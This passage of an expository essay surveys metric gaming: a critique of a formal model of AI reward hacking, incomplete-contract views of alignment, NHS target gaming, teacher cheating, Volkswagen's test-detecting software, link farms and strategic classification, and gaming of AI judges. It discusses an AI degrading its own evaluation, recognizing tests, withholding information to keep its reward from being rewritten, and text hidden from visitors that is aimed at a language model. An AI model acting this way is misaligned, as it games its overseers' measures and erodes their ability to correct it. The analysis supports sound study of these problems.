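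They also propose to predict reward hacking before a model's release by dividing the agent's weight on each quality by its true weight. They call this ratio the distortion index and claim that, if all qualities respond to effort in the same way, the agent will overinvest in any measured quality whose index is above 1. But the claim fails when another quality has a much higher index. If the example had a third task, and the two measured tasks had reward weights of 1.2 and 5, the first task's index would be 1.1, yet the agent would put only about 1.2 units into it, compared with 3.3 in the ideal split. The index still puts equally valuable tasks in the right order.

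### Does the problem grow with the number of tools?

Wang and Huang use the fifth axiom to argue that AI agents become harder to evaluate fully as they gain tools such as web browsers and databases. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who can check two qualities per tool would cover at most 36% of them with 10 tools and 4% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. They conclude that reward hacking becomes more severe without bound.

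Their assumptions imply that coverage shrinks but don't establish that severity grows. They rely on Proposition 1 for the growing severity, but it shows only that there is a loss whenever coverage is incomplete, not that the loss grows as coverage falls. The table extends the earlier example, keeping the same λ, the square-root outputs and the single measured task.

| Number of tasks | Reward weight on the measured task | Share of effort it receives | Loss against the ideal |
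|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 90% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 2 | 8% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 99% | 80.3% |

Between the first row and the second, coverage falls from a half to a hundredth, but the loss also falls because one measured task can't draw much effort away from 99 others that the agent also values. In this example, the loss grows only if the total reward weight rises with the number of tasks, as it does in the last row. Developers might well scale rewards that way, but Wang and Huang don't list it among their assumptions. As a direct test, they suggest giving the same model more and more tools and seeing whether its work gets worse on the qualities nobody checks.

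### When degrading the evaluation pays better than working

So far the agent has taken the evaluation as it found it. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime. In what they call the Campbell regime, the agent spends some of its effort on making its work harder to evaluate, for example by producing output too intricate for the grader to follow. (Manheim and Garrabrant use Campbell's name for something else, an agent that filters what the principal gets to choose from.)

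Wang and Huang conjecture that agents move from the first regime to the second at some level of capability, which they model as the amount of effort an agent can spend. An agent with little effort to spend gains most by working, because the first units of effort on any task are very productive. As its budget grows, further work adds less and less, until the agent gains more by degrading the evaluation. They also conjecture that, over some range above this threshold, a more capable agent may leave the principal worse off. They present this as an economic version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which the agent's objective stays the same and only the returns to work and manipulation change.

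Wang and Huang say they have not proved either conjecture. One missing step is to show that the net benefit of manipulation rises steadily with capability. The source of that benefit is also a problem. Under the formula behind Proposition 1, an agent that makes a quality unmeasurable loses the reward for it, so it would never spend effort doing this. The conjecture therefore needs a separate gain from manipulation. They refer to a "gaming payoff" that grows with capability, but they don't derive it from the model. Manipulation would bring such a gain if the grader assumed that work it couldn't follow was good, but not if it marked such work down.

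### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A principal could avoid distortion with a *complete contract*, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but economists and legal scholars have long recognized that people can rarely write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, which leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. People fail to foresee some events, find others too costly to write into a contract, and leave out facts that no court could verify. Developers face similar limits when they write reward functions, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard mistakes in reward functions as routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument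 to language models, for which a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible answer to every prompt.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask lesson to AI as well. The developer of a self-driving car can reward speed precisely but consideration for other drivers only crudely, so the developer may do best to reward speed less than it could.

Contracts between people work despite having gaps because law and custom fill the gaps. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, because they expect to be blamed or charged if they break it. A robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will have to learn to predict what a community would condemn and treat it as a penalty.

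The analogy with employees is weakest on the question of aims. An employee has their own aims, and the employer can only make some kinds of conduct pay better than others. A developer sets the AI's aim, so in principle the two share a goal and the AI needs no incentive to pursue it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this a "seemingly critical difference". They reply that the developer can install only the reward function it managed to write, and that the AI's interests conflict with people's wherever that function differs from what people want. They add, more speculatively, that a very capable AI might withhold information to stop people from rewriting its reward, much as an employee might hold out for compensation before accepting new terms.

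The analogy fits reinforcement learning even less well, because the measure itself shapes many of a model's dispositions. Wang and Huang treat λ as fixed when they work out how the agent divides its effort, but training on a measure may also change how much weight the model gives to anything else.

Economists favor weak incentives partly because they protect employees from risk, but a language model has no obvious counterpart to a worker's fear of a bad year. Strong incentives can still distort a model's behavior, though weakening them is a less dependable remedy than it is for people. A builder on a fixed wage still does some careful work because he is willing to do it without extra pay. If a developer leaves a quality out of the reward, the model will show that quality only if its earlier training disposed it to.

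A developer should sometimes exaggerate the reward, because the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can preserve habits that users dislike. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user who values these answers at 1 and 2. If the developer uses those values as rewards, the model gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time, and the user gets an average value of 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3, the figures rise to 69% and 1.69. The paper's best scheme gives the maximum reward to every answer above a threshold and nothing to those below it, with a cap on the maximum to limit reward hacking. The example assumes that the developer knows the user's values exactly, so it doesn't show how exaggerating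 the reward could magnify errors in measuring them.

AI systems can be principals too. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) consider a supervising model that hands out subtasks to other models. The supervisor can't see everything the other models have read or how they reached their answers, and if their goals differ from its own, it has the same problem as an employer. Rauba and colleagues recommend the economists' remedies, including closer monitoring, better screening and rewards tied to outcomes. Such rewards work on an employee who wants the money, but might not work on a model.

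## How targets corrupt indicators in public institutions and firms

The multitask model predicts that agents will neglect whatever a measure leaves out, but it doesn't show how often this happens in schools and hospitals or how much harm it does. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell originally presented these as two laws, the first about damage to the indicator and the second about damage to the processes it monitors.

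One of his examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that the police solve. Some police forces under pressure to raise it delayed recording complaints until they had solved the crimes, which made the rate misleading even if policing was otherwise unchanged. In other cases, burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some they had not committed. This damaged justice as well as the statistic. An audit of complaints would expose the missing records, but an audit of confessions might miss the false ones because they could all be properly signed.

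Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. He came closest to a comparison in discussing Chicago's vote count and census. People distrusted the vote count, even though election officials guarded it with elaborate precautions, but widely trusted the census, which had few. He thought this was because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until shortly before he wrote, nobody had used the census to decide much.

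### Five forms of gaming

Better-documented cases have appeared since, many of them in England's National Health Service (NHS). From 2001 the government gave each NHS organization an annual star rating based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers whose organizations did badly risked public shame and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects evidence of how these managers responded.

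Some organisations shifted effort towards whatever the targets covered. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its figures for new patients could have been accurate, but the cancellations and delays caused 25 patients to lose their sight over two years, and that is probably an undercount.

Choosing easy cases is another way to raise a score. Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. There is anecdotal evidence that publishing surgeons' death rates leads them to avoid high-risk patients, who have the most to gain from surgery. About 2% of patients die, so a surgeon who operates on 100 people a year can expect two deaths, and one more raises the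 rate by half.

Where a target sets a cutoff, results tend to bunch just inside it. The NHS wanted emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours, and a study of waiting times found a peak at four hours. A patient who leaves after three hours and fifty minutes counts the same as one who leaves after an hour. Soviet factory managers had a further reason to stay close to the target, because planners based next year's target on this year's output. According to one economist, a wise director would exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%.

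Bunching can also indicate falsified records. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The number of calls normally falls gradually as response times lengthen, but some services reported a spike at eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit. Auditors also found that nine NHS trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of these adjustments were made by junior staff following mistaken procedures, and others looked deliberate.

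Finally, agents can influence the people who measure them, or those people may already share their interest in good results. Officials who supervised Soviet factories had a stake in the same production figures as the factory managers, so they tolerated or even encouraged gaming. Bevan and Hood suggest that a suspicious observer might see something similar in England. Much of the data came from the organizations under assessment, and nobody audited it systematically. Ministers who wanted to announce success had little reason to check it more closely.

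### Cheating teachers in Chicago

Some educators do alter answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) used pupils' answers to every question on a standard test from 1993 to 2000 to look for classrooms in Chicago's public schools that showed two signs of cheating at once.

One sign is a gain that doesn't last. Altering answers raises a class's scores this year but teaches the pupils nothing, so they should gain unusually little the year after. Jacob and Levitt put this into a formula:

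SCORE = g₁² + (1 − g₂)²

Here g₁ is the class's rank, from 0 to 1, for its gain this year, and g₂ is the rank for the same pupils' gain next year. A class ranked 0.5 in both years scores 0.5. One ranked 0.95 and then 0.10 scores about 1.71.

The other sign is a strange pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same long block of answers, or a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In honest classrooms the two signs are largely unrelated, so Jacob and Levitt could estimate how many classes cheated by comparing the number that showed both signs with the number expected by chance. They concluded that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method caught fewer than 60% of cases when they simulated a teacher who corrected six answers for half the class.

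In spring 2002 the school system let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table shows the average reading gain since the previous spring, in the test's standard points. The citywide average gain on the official test was 14.3 points.

| Classrooms | Gain on the official test | Gain on the retest |
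|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected cheats lost more than half their gains, while the teachers with large gains and ordinary-looking answers lost nothing. In mathematics, the suspected cheats lost about a third and the apparently good teachers lost about a tenth. This is strong evidence that the method can distinguish cheating from good teaching, which a rule against large gains could not do.

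Jacob and Levitt also found that cheating increased when more depended on the scores. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon began holding back pupils in some grades who failed the test. In classrooms with low past scores, each policy raised the rate of cheating by roughly half a percentage point, from an average of 1.1% on any one test. Classrooms with high past scores, which had little to fear, showed no significant change. The threat of closure seems to have been enough to encourage cheating, since the city didn't close and restaff any elementary school on probation during those years.

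### A car that passed only in the laboratory

Retesting worked in Chicago because the teachers had no control over the second test. A second measurement also exposed Volkswagen. The company equipped some of its diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, cars that met the standard in the laboratory emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reported that roughly 482,000 of the cars were in the United States. A research group found that emissions on the road didn't match those in the laboratory, and the agency formally accused the company in September 2015.

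Volkswagen's software made its cars run clean only while they were being tested, so nobody had to falsify a reading. Some English hospitals similarly brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. The adversary in the Volkswagen case was the company, since the software could not have adapted to a new test until an engineer rewrote it. An AI model, however, might come to recognize tests without anyone having planned it.

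### Did the English targets work?

The star ratings coincided with large improvements in the figures. In 2002, 23% of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department, and by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. All UK ambulance services had the same eight-minute target, but only England used it to rank them (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). Some English services reached as few as 40% of the most urgent calls in time before the ranking, and even the worst reached nearly 70% afterwards.

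Some of the reported improvement had not happened. Officially, emergency departments dealt with 96% of patients within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they were dealt with that quickly. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. In the studies Bevan and Hood collected, between 7% and 33% of organizations gamed their figures. Without a systematic audit, Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real.

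*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) estimated the effect of targets on waits for planned treatment by comparing England with Scotland. The two countries shared a health policy until 1999. England then set a maximum wait of 18 months for March 2001 and cut it in steps to six months by December 2005, and managers who missed the targets risked losing their jobs. Scotland adopted no comparable regime until late in the period. The study subtracted the change in Scottish waits between 1997 and 2004 from the change in English waits, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally.

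By this estimate, the targets shortened the average wait by 13 days and the 90th percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceed, by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11% more planned patients than they would have on the Scottish trend. They didn't admit fewer emergency patients or send people home sooner. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), by the same researchers, found that the choice between published and unpublished data affected the comparison, but England improved relative to Scotland in both.

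The death rate within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack also fell, by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland. This casts some doubt on the method, because people with heart attacks don't join a waiting list. Something else in English hospitals was probably improving at the same time, and it could have shortened waits too.

Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals with one another. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would breach the waiting-time target unless it treated them within the next three months. For an average hospital, each extra percentage point led to about 40 more admissions a quarter. It also led the hospital to remove 14 more patients from the list and suspend 8 more, which paused the count of their waiting time. Hospitals could legitimately do this when, for example, a patient died or was too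 ill for surgery, but such reasons shouldn't become more common as a deadline approaches.

So treatment really did increase, but there was also a fair amount of list management, which may or may not have been harmless. Propper and colleagues think it probably was, because death rates were no higher in hospitals under more pressure. They acknowledge that these rates cover only patients whom the hospitals treated, not those who dropped off the list. Death rates also wouldn't have reflected the harm to the eye patients who went blind.

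The four-hour emergency target originally required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients within that time. Managers could lose their jobs for missing it, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the bunching of waits around four hours to estimate the target's effects. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department, and doctors treated them more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital. Mortality fell by 14%, even though these changes in treatment look like a distortion of medical judgment.

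Mortality fell most in the groups of patients whose waits fell most, while extra admissions showed no such pattern. Writing on the economics site VoxEU, the researchers say this strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that shorter waits saved the lives. Either way, the policy that produced the peak at four hours, which Bevan and Hood list as evidence of gaming, seems to have helped patients a great deal.

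### Why some targets do better than others

Propper and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the waiting-time targets succeeded, but did not test them against one another. Most people agreed that long waits were a serious problem, so staff may have been willing to work harder. The government announced the targets years in advance and kept tightening them, so hospitals had more reason to reorganize and much less to gain from keeping patients waiting just under the current limit, since those waits would breach the next one. Hospitals also received more money. Waits still fell after the researchers accounted for spending and staffing, but extra money makes it easier to reorganize.

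The King's Fund's *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care*, a review by a British health charity, also found that successful efforts usually combined several strategies, including having enough staff and facilities to treat people. Targets alone are not sufficient, because a manager who has no honest way to meet a target can only miss it or game it. In June 2024 the English NHS was missing nine of its eleven waiting-time targets, and Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) argued for a small number of targets that reflect how much care the service can provide.

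It probably also matters that patients care about waiting itself. If a hospital really shortens the wait for an operation, the patient benefits whatever the manager's motives, whereas a test score is worth much less to a pupil who hasn't learned anything.

Someone independent has to check the records. Bevan and Hood recommend regular data audits, in-person inspections and some uncertainty about what assessors will measure and when. They expect these steps to reduce gaming but not eliminate it.

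In July 2026, the inspector general of Washington, D.C. reported a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" in the police department's controls over its crime statistics between 2015 and 2025 (Fields, 2026, *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*). The inspector general linked errors in how officers classified crimes to the 2013 closure of an independent unit that reviewed the figures. The federal government had accused the city of manipulating the numbers, but the investigation did not indicate fraud or intent. Inaccurate statistics are therefore not enough to establish gaming, though a department without a review unit also has trouble proving its honesty. The inspector general recommended a permanent independent unit with the power to send reports back to officers for correction.

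## Gaming search rankings and automated decisions

A search engine company has much less power over the people it judges than ministers had over English hospitals. It can't inspect site owners' premises or dismiss them, and an owner caught gaming the rankings can start again under a new name. Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them. Some site owners responded by adding thousands of popular search terms, often in text that visitors couldn't see.

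Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, the founders of Google, proposed making heavy use of links in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). Their method, *PageRank*, treats a link as a recommendation. It counts for more if it comes from a high-scoring page, and for less if that page also links to many others. The score of a page A is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d[PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

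where T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d, the damping factor, is usually 0.85. If every page has at least one link, the average score is 1. Brin and Page explain the score by imagining a "random surfer". At each step the surfer clicks a random link with probability d, and otherwise jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. The more often the surfer visits a page, the higher its score.

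Because of the random jumps, every page gets 0.15 points even if no other page links to it. Anyone who creates enough pages can direct those points to a single page by linking to it from all the others.

### How a link farm works

Suppose a shop owner sets up k = 100 supporting pages that link only to the shop's page, the target. The target links back to all of them, and nobody else links to any of these pages. If t is the target's score and s is the score of each supporting page, then

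s = (1 − d) + dt/k

t = (1 − d) + dks

Substituting the first equation into the second gives t = (1 + dk)/(1 + d) = 86/1.85, so the target scores about 46 times as much as the average page. Each supporting page scores about 0.55. The farm's 101 pages have a total score of 101, the same as 101 average pages, but the target, which is the page that makes money, has nearly half of it.

If the target linked to nothing instead of linking back to its supporting pages, it would score only 12.9, because surfers who reached it would have nowhere to click. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, prove that no arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score than the one with links back. They also show that two farm owners can both gain by combining their farms. If each has 100 supporting pages, and the two targets link only to each other, each target's score rises from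 46 to 86. The supporting pages drop to the minimum of 0.15, and the targets share the rest.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote that spammers were already using these techniques widely. But in Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, a search marketer who had not yet read the whole paper objected that good link spammers no longer linked their own pages to one another and instead got links from as many pages as possible.

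### Countermeasures and replies

Brin and Page had written that if the surfer always jumps to a chosen page or group of pages, it can become nearly impossible to mislead the system deliberately. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) used a version of this idea to filter out spam, relying on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A person checks a small set of sites, and the surfer jumps only to those that pass. Trust then spreads along the links from these sites, weakening at each step.

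The researchers tried TrustRank on 31 million sites indexed by the search engine AltaVista. To choose which sites to check by hand, they ranked sites by how many others a surfer could reach from them. The top of this list was full of spam because some spammers had copied an entire public directory of websites. After removing sites that no major directory listed, they checked 1,250 and kept 178.

They then divided each ranking into 20 bands and compared the two on a sample of 748 sites, which one of the researchers had classified by hand. Under PageRank, almost a fifth of the sampled sites in the second-highest band were spam, as were about half of those in the ninth and tenth. Under TrustRank, the top five bands had virtually no spam. TrustRank couldn't distinguish good from bad among more than a third of all the sites, because they had no incoming links and so received no trust.

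TrustRank makes the shop owner's 100 supporting pages worthless on their own, since the surfer never jumps to them. But the farm can still multiply the trust it gets from a single link on a trusted site. If the target and its supporting pages link only to each other, the target scores 1/(1 − d²), or about 3.6, times what the outside link alone would give it. One supporting page is enough for this, so the owner gains more by finding trusted links than by building more pages. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe how spammers get such links by posting them on unmoderated message boards, or by setting up a "honey pot", a site with useful material that attracts links from others and has hidden links to spam.

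Search companies then became more selective about which links they counted. In 2005 Google and its main rivals began to support a "nofollow" tag, which lets the owner of a blog or message board mark visitors' links so that they earn no credit. Google's Penguin update of 2012 lowered the ranking of sites with manipulative links, so a business could now try to harm a competitor by pointing bad links at its site. Google soon let site owners disown links, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to discount bad links instead of demoting the whole site. A spammer still loses the money spent on a link that Google ignores, but pointing such a link at a competitor's site does not lower that site's ranking.

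Search engines now use language models to write answers, and site owners want those answers to mention their sites. Marketers call the work of getting mentioned generative engine optimization. It can help readers, for example when a site states a price clearly or gives a source for a figure. But site owners have long hidden text on their pages to influence search engines, and some now hide instructions for a model the same way. Brin and Page warned in 1998 that people would abuse any text that a search engine reads and visitors don't see.

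### Strategic classification

Colleges, lenders and employers that use software to make decisions face a similar problem. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Once parents find out, they can improve their child's chances by filling an attic with books that nobody reads.

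Hardt and colleagues model this as a game. The principal first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their observable features. Each agent then sees the rule and changes their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort it takes to change. The principal wants its decisions to match what people deserved before they changed anything.

The best rule therefore takes the agents' response into account. When the cost is the price of what an agent adds, such as the extra books, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a rule that is almost as accurate as possible. For some other kinds of cost, they show that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can reliably come close. They also tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little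 gaming and their estimates of the spammers' costs were inaccurate.

For example, an employer wants to hire everyone whose true test score is at least 70. Each candidate values the job at 10 units and loses 1 unit for every point they fake, so they are willing to fake up to 10 points. If the employer sets the bar at 70, unqualified candidates with true scores between 60 and 70 also get in. If the employer raises the bar to 80, only candidates with true scores of at least 70 get in, but those below 80 must now fake points to be hired.

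### Who pays for a stricter rule

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the *social burden* as the average cost a qualified person must bear to be accepted. They compare other bars with the one a principal would set if nobody gamed, and prove that, for a broad class of costs, any bar that makes the principal's decisions more accurate when people do game also increases this burden.

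The table shows what happens in the example if there is one candidate at each whole-number score. It follows Milli and colleagues in assuming that a candidate who would only break even fakes anyway. (Hardt and colleagues assume the opposite, which changes only the borderline cases.)

| Bar | Lowest true score that passes | Unqualified people hired | Spent on faking by the unqualified | Spent on faking by the qualified |
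|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 10 | 55 | 0 |
| 75 | 65 | 5 | 40 | 15 |
| 80 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

Candidates spend 55 on faking in every case. Raising the bar only shifts that spending from people who don't deserve the job to people who do. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) similarly argues that, with a bar of 50, the principal could have recognized the deserving candidates as qualified if it hadn't had to worry about cheating.

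The higher bar also works only if qualified people are willing to cheat. A candidate with a true score of 75 who refuses to fake is hired when the bar is 70 and rejected when it is 80. Milli and colleagues suggest that a principal might raise its bar gradually, because people take time to learn how to game a rule. They mention self-published romance authors who shared ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations in private chat groups.

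Gaming also costs some people more than others. Suppose each faked point costs one group of candidates 2 instead of 1. They can fake only five points, so when the bar is 80, those with true scores from 70 to 74 lose out to people who are no better qualified. Milli and colleagues prove that when two groups differ only in the cost of gaming, raising the bar never narrows the gap in burden between them and generally widens it.

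Discouraging gaming can burden one group more than another even when raising a score is equally hard for both. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Under the study's model, a lender that raises its threshold to discourage gaming therefore puts more of the extra burden on creditworthy black applicants. Milli and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, how hard it is to gain a point, so the results are better evidence of which group bears the larger burden than of how much larger it is.

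An employer might try to prevent gaming by keeping the bar secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this is reliable, because details leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. Secrecy can also backfire even if the bar stays secret. Suppose the bar is 80 and every candidate thinks it is 78. Candidates with true scores from 68 to 77 fake their way to 78 and fail. Those at 78 and 79 also fail, because they see no need to fake. The employer rejects all ten qualified candidates below 80, whom it would have hired if it had announced the bar. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows more generally that small errors in people's guesses about a rule can greatly increase the principal's errors.

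### Gaming or getting better?

In the employer's example, nobody's true score changes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) identifies this as a key assumption of the original model, in which changing one's features never changes the outcome the principal cares about. But people can also respond to a test by learning something, which a principal would usually want.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a principal can reward the effort it wants. In their main example, a teacher grades students on an exam and on homework. Students can study, cheat on the exam or copy their homework from the internet. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the exam mark, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each.

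If only the exam counts, students do best by cheating. If the two marks count equally, they do best by studying, because an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying remains the best choice for any exam weight between one-third and two-thirds. An hour of cheating or copying raises one mark by more than an hour of studying would, but studying raises both.

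This stops working if studying raises marks too slowly. If an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each mark, a student can get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and still have 20 minutes left. The student then has no reason to study under any grading scheme that rewards higher marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever this kind of substitution isn't possible, some weighted sum of the marks will get the student to study. A more elaborate scheme therefore can't succeed where every weighted sum fails.

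The result suggests a solution to the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where the builder neglects care as soon as the owner pays for punctuality. The owner could look for a second measure that care also improves. But Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the principal knows how each kind of effort affects each measure, and that agents respond optimally. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this line of work to agents who may not fully understand the rule or what affects what.

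A principal often doesn't know which responses are improvements. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a software company that prefers applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, which leads applicants to contribute more. The company has encouraged improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but gaming if good programmers merely tend to contribute more. It can't tell which is true from the correlation between contributing and skill in its records, because both explanations predict the same correlation. It could find out by experiment, for example by paying randomly chosen applicants to contribute and later testing everyone's skills.

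Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. Anyone with a general method for designing rules that encourage improvement could also use it to work out which features cause which, so designing such rules is at least as hard as discovering causes.

A rule need not be limited to features that cause the quality the principal wants. An exam score is an effect of understanding, yet an exam can encourage pupils to study if that is the easiest way to raise their scores. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same kind. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) goes further and argues that labelling an observable feature as causal or non-causal can be meaningless, because people often change it by changing something unobserved. For example, the same rise in an exam score can come from studying or from cheating.

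Miller and colleagues define a rule as encouraging improvement if people's responses to it raise their true quality on average, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. By this definition, a rule that nobody responds to encourages gaming, and a rule can encourage improvement even if many people cheat. The definition is useful for comparing rules, but not for identifying who gamed them.

### Predictions that change what they predict

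Predictions can affect behaviour even when nobody is trying to game them. If an app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and the traffic gets heavier. *Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that influence what they predict, and includes strategic classification as a special case. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish *stable* rules from *optimal* ones. A rule is stable if no other rule would make fewer errors on the data that people produce in response to it. It is optimal if it makes the fewest errors when each rule is judged on the data that people produce in response to that rule.

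The employer could easily end up with a stable rule that isn't optimal. Suppose it learns after each round how good every candidate really was, and sets the next bar wherever it would have worked best on the scores it has just seen. With the bar at 70, eleven candidates present a score of exactly 70, and ten of them are unqualified, so the employer raises the bar to 71. It keeps raising the bar a point at a time until 75, where six of the eleven candidates who present that score are qualified. The employer then has no reason to go higher, though it is still hiring five unqualified people and a bar of 80 would let in none. It can't learn this from its data, which don't show how candidates would respond to a bar of 80.

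Retraining a rule on new data in this way is a common response when its accuracy declines. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe conditions under which retraining is certain to settle on a stable rule. The main one is that behaviour doesn't change too much when the rule does. They also point out that a company can reduce its errors by *steering*, which means changing people's behaviour to make it easier to predict. For example, if a video platform displays a video prominently because it predicts a visitor will like it, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it.

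## Outsiders who game AI judges, leaderboards and reward models

Authors, job applicants and AI companies, like website owners, have reasons to influence the language models that judge their work. Language models became judges because human judges were slow and expensive and simpler programs were crude. A program can mark an essay by counting the words it shares with a sample answer, but two good essays may share few words. In 2023 the researchers who created two chatbot tests, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, found that a strong model with written judging instructions tended to prefer the same answers as people. According to *CDRRM* (2026), others then extended the method to judging reasoning and safety. Companies also use AI judges to check their own products. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) cites education studies in which models' marks for essays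 and short answers agreed fairly well with people's when the criteria were explicit.

Scientific conferences receive more papers than their reviewers can handle. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, almost always unpaid, and are tempted to automate it.

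An AI judge is easier to study than a human one. An author can ask a language model, but not a human referee, to mark a hundred drafts, and then submit the one that scores best. The same model may also judge thousands of people's work, so a trick that works once can work many times.

The judges have known weaknesses, such as favouring longer answers or whichever answer comes first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges and collected 541,000 judgments. Some models' rank as judges changed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. Judges that gave the same verdict when asked twice often had a severe bias towards one position. Consistency doesn't rule out such a bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would also be consistent.

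Using several judges may not help much if one trick fools them all. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight judges, therefore measures both how often each judge is right and whether the judges make the same errors. A judge that is accurate on ordinary work may still be vulnerable to manipulation. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found AI judges a workable substitute for people in basic quality and security checks, but did not test them against attack. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) cites an earlier study in which "null models", which ignore the question and always return the same text, won a large share of comparisons on automatic benchmarks.

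### Papers written for an AI reviewer

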